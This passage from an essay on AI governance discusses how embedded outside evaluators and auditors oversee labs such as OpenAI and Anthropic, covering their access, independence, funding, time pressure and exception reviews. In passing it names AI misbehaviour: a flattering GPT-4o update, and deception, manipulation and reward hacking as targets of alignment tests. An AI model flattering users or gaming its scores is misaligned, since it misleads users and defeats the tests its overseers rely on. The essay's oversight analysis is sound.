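OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied in the same report that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved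 list.

What the assessments cover matters even more for exceptions. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions. METR's terms with Anthropic are more promising because they let METR publish on the company's practices.

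Even a well-informed evaluator may have little influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. For one thing, a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas AI evaluators work at the company's invitation.

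Funding also affects independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it will pay the consulting firm Accenture to serve as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money and so wouldn't depend on the company for funding.

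Employees may hesitate to talk to evaluators even if the contract allows it. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

### What auditors miss and what they cost

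An auditor who checks a company against its written criteria will miss whatever the criteria leave out. An audit of exceptions would not have covered HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, because OpenAI didn't need an exception to launch it.

Auditors can avoid some of this by examining the criteria. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Its examples are deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. These harms are already known, but a review of scope could still expose a gap. Auditors who can read testers' written objections can also learn of problems that the criteria don't cover.

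Auditors also need time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. The researchers considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. Auditors under such pressure are likely to concentrate on known problems and do little open-ended searching.

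Disclosure may give staff another reason to keep exception records vague. A company can reduce that incentive by giving auditors the full record and publishing only a summary with the auditors' conclusions, much as METR did in its 2025 review, though readers then have to trust the auditors on evidence they can't see. It also helps to require testable predictions rather than promises to "manage the risk appropriately". If a team forecasts that its monitor will miss 90 attacks a month, an auditor can later compare that figure with the best available count.

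Giving outsiders access creates security risks too. In 2026, METR disclosed one incident in which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator with employee-like access to several developers would be an attractive target.

The most practical objection to outside approval is that it could delay an urgent fix. If attackers are exploiting a flaw, waiting two weeks for an auditor might do more harm than releasing an imperfect repair. But most urgent measures reduce risk without requiring an exception. Withdrawing HH, for example, did not mean waiving a safety requirement. If a repair fails a requirement, the company could approve it internally for a few days while an outsider reviews the decision. These emergency approvals would need their own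 limit on renewals, because a team that is late for the ordinary review can easily call its launch urgent.
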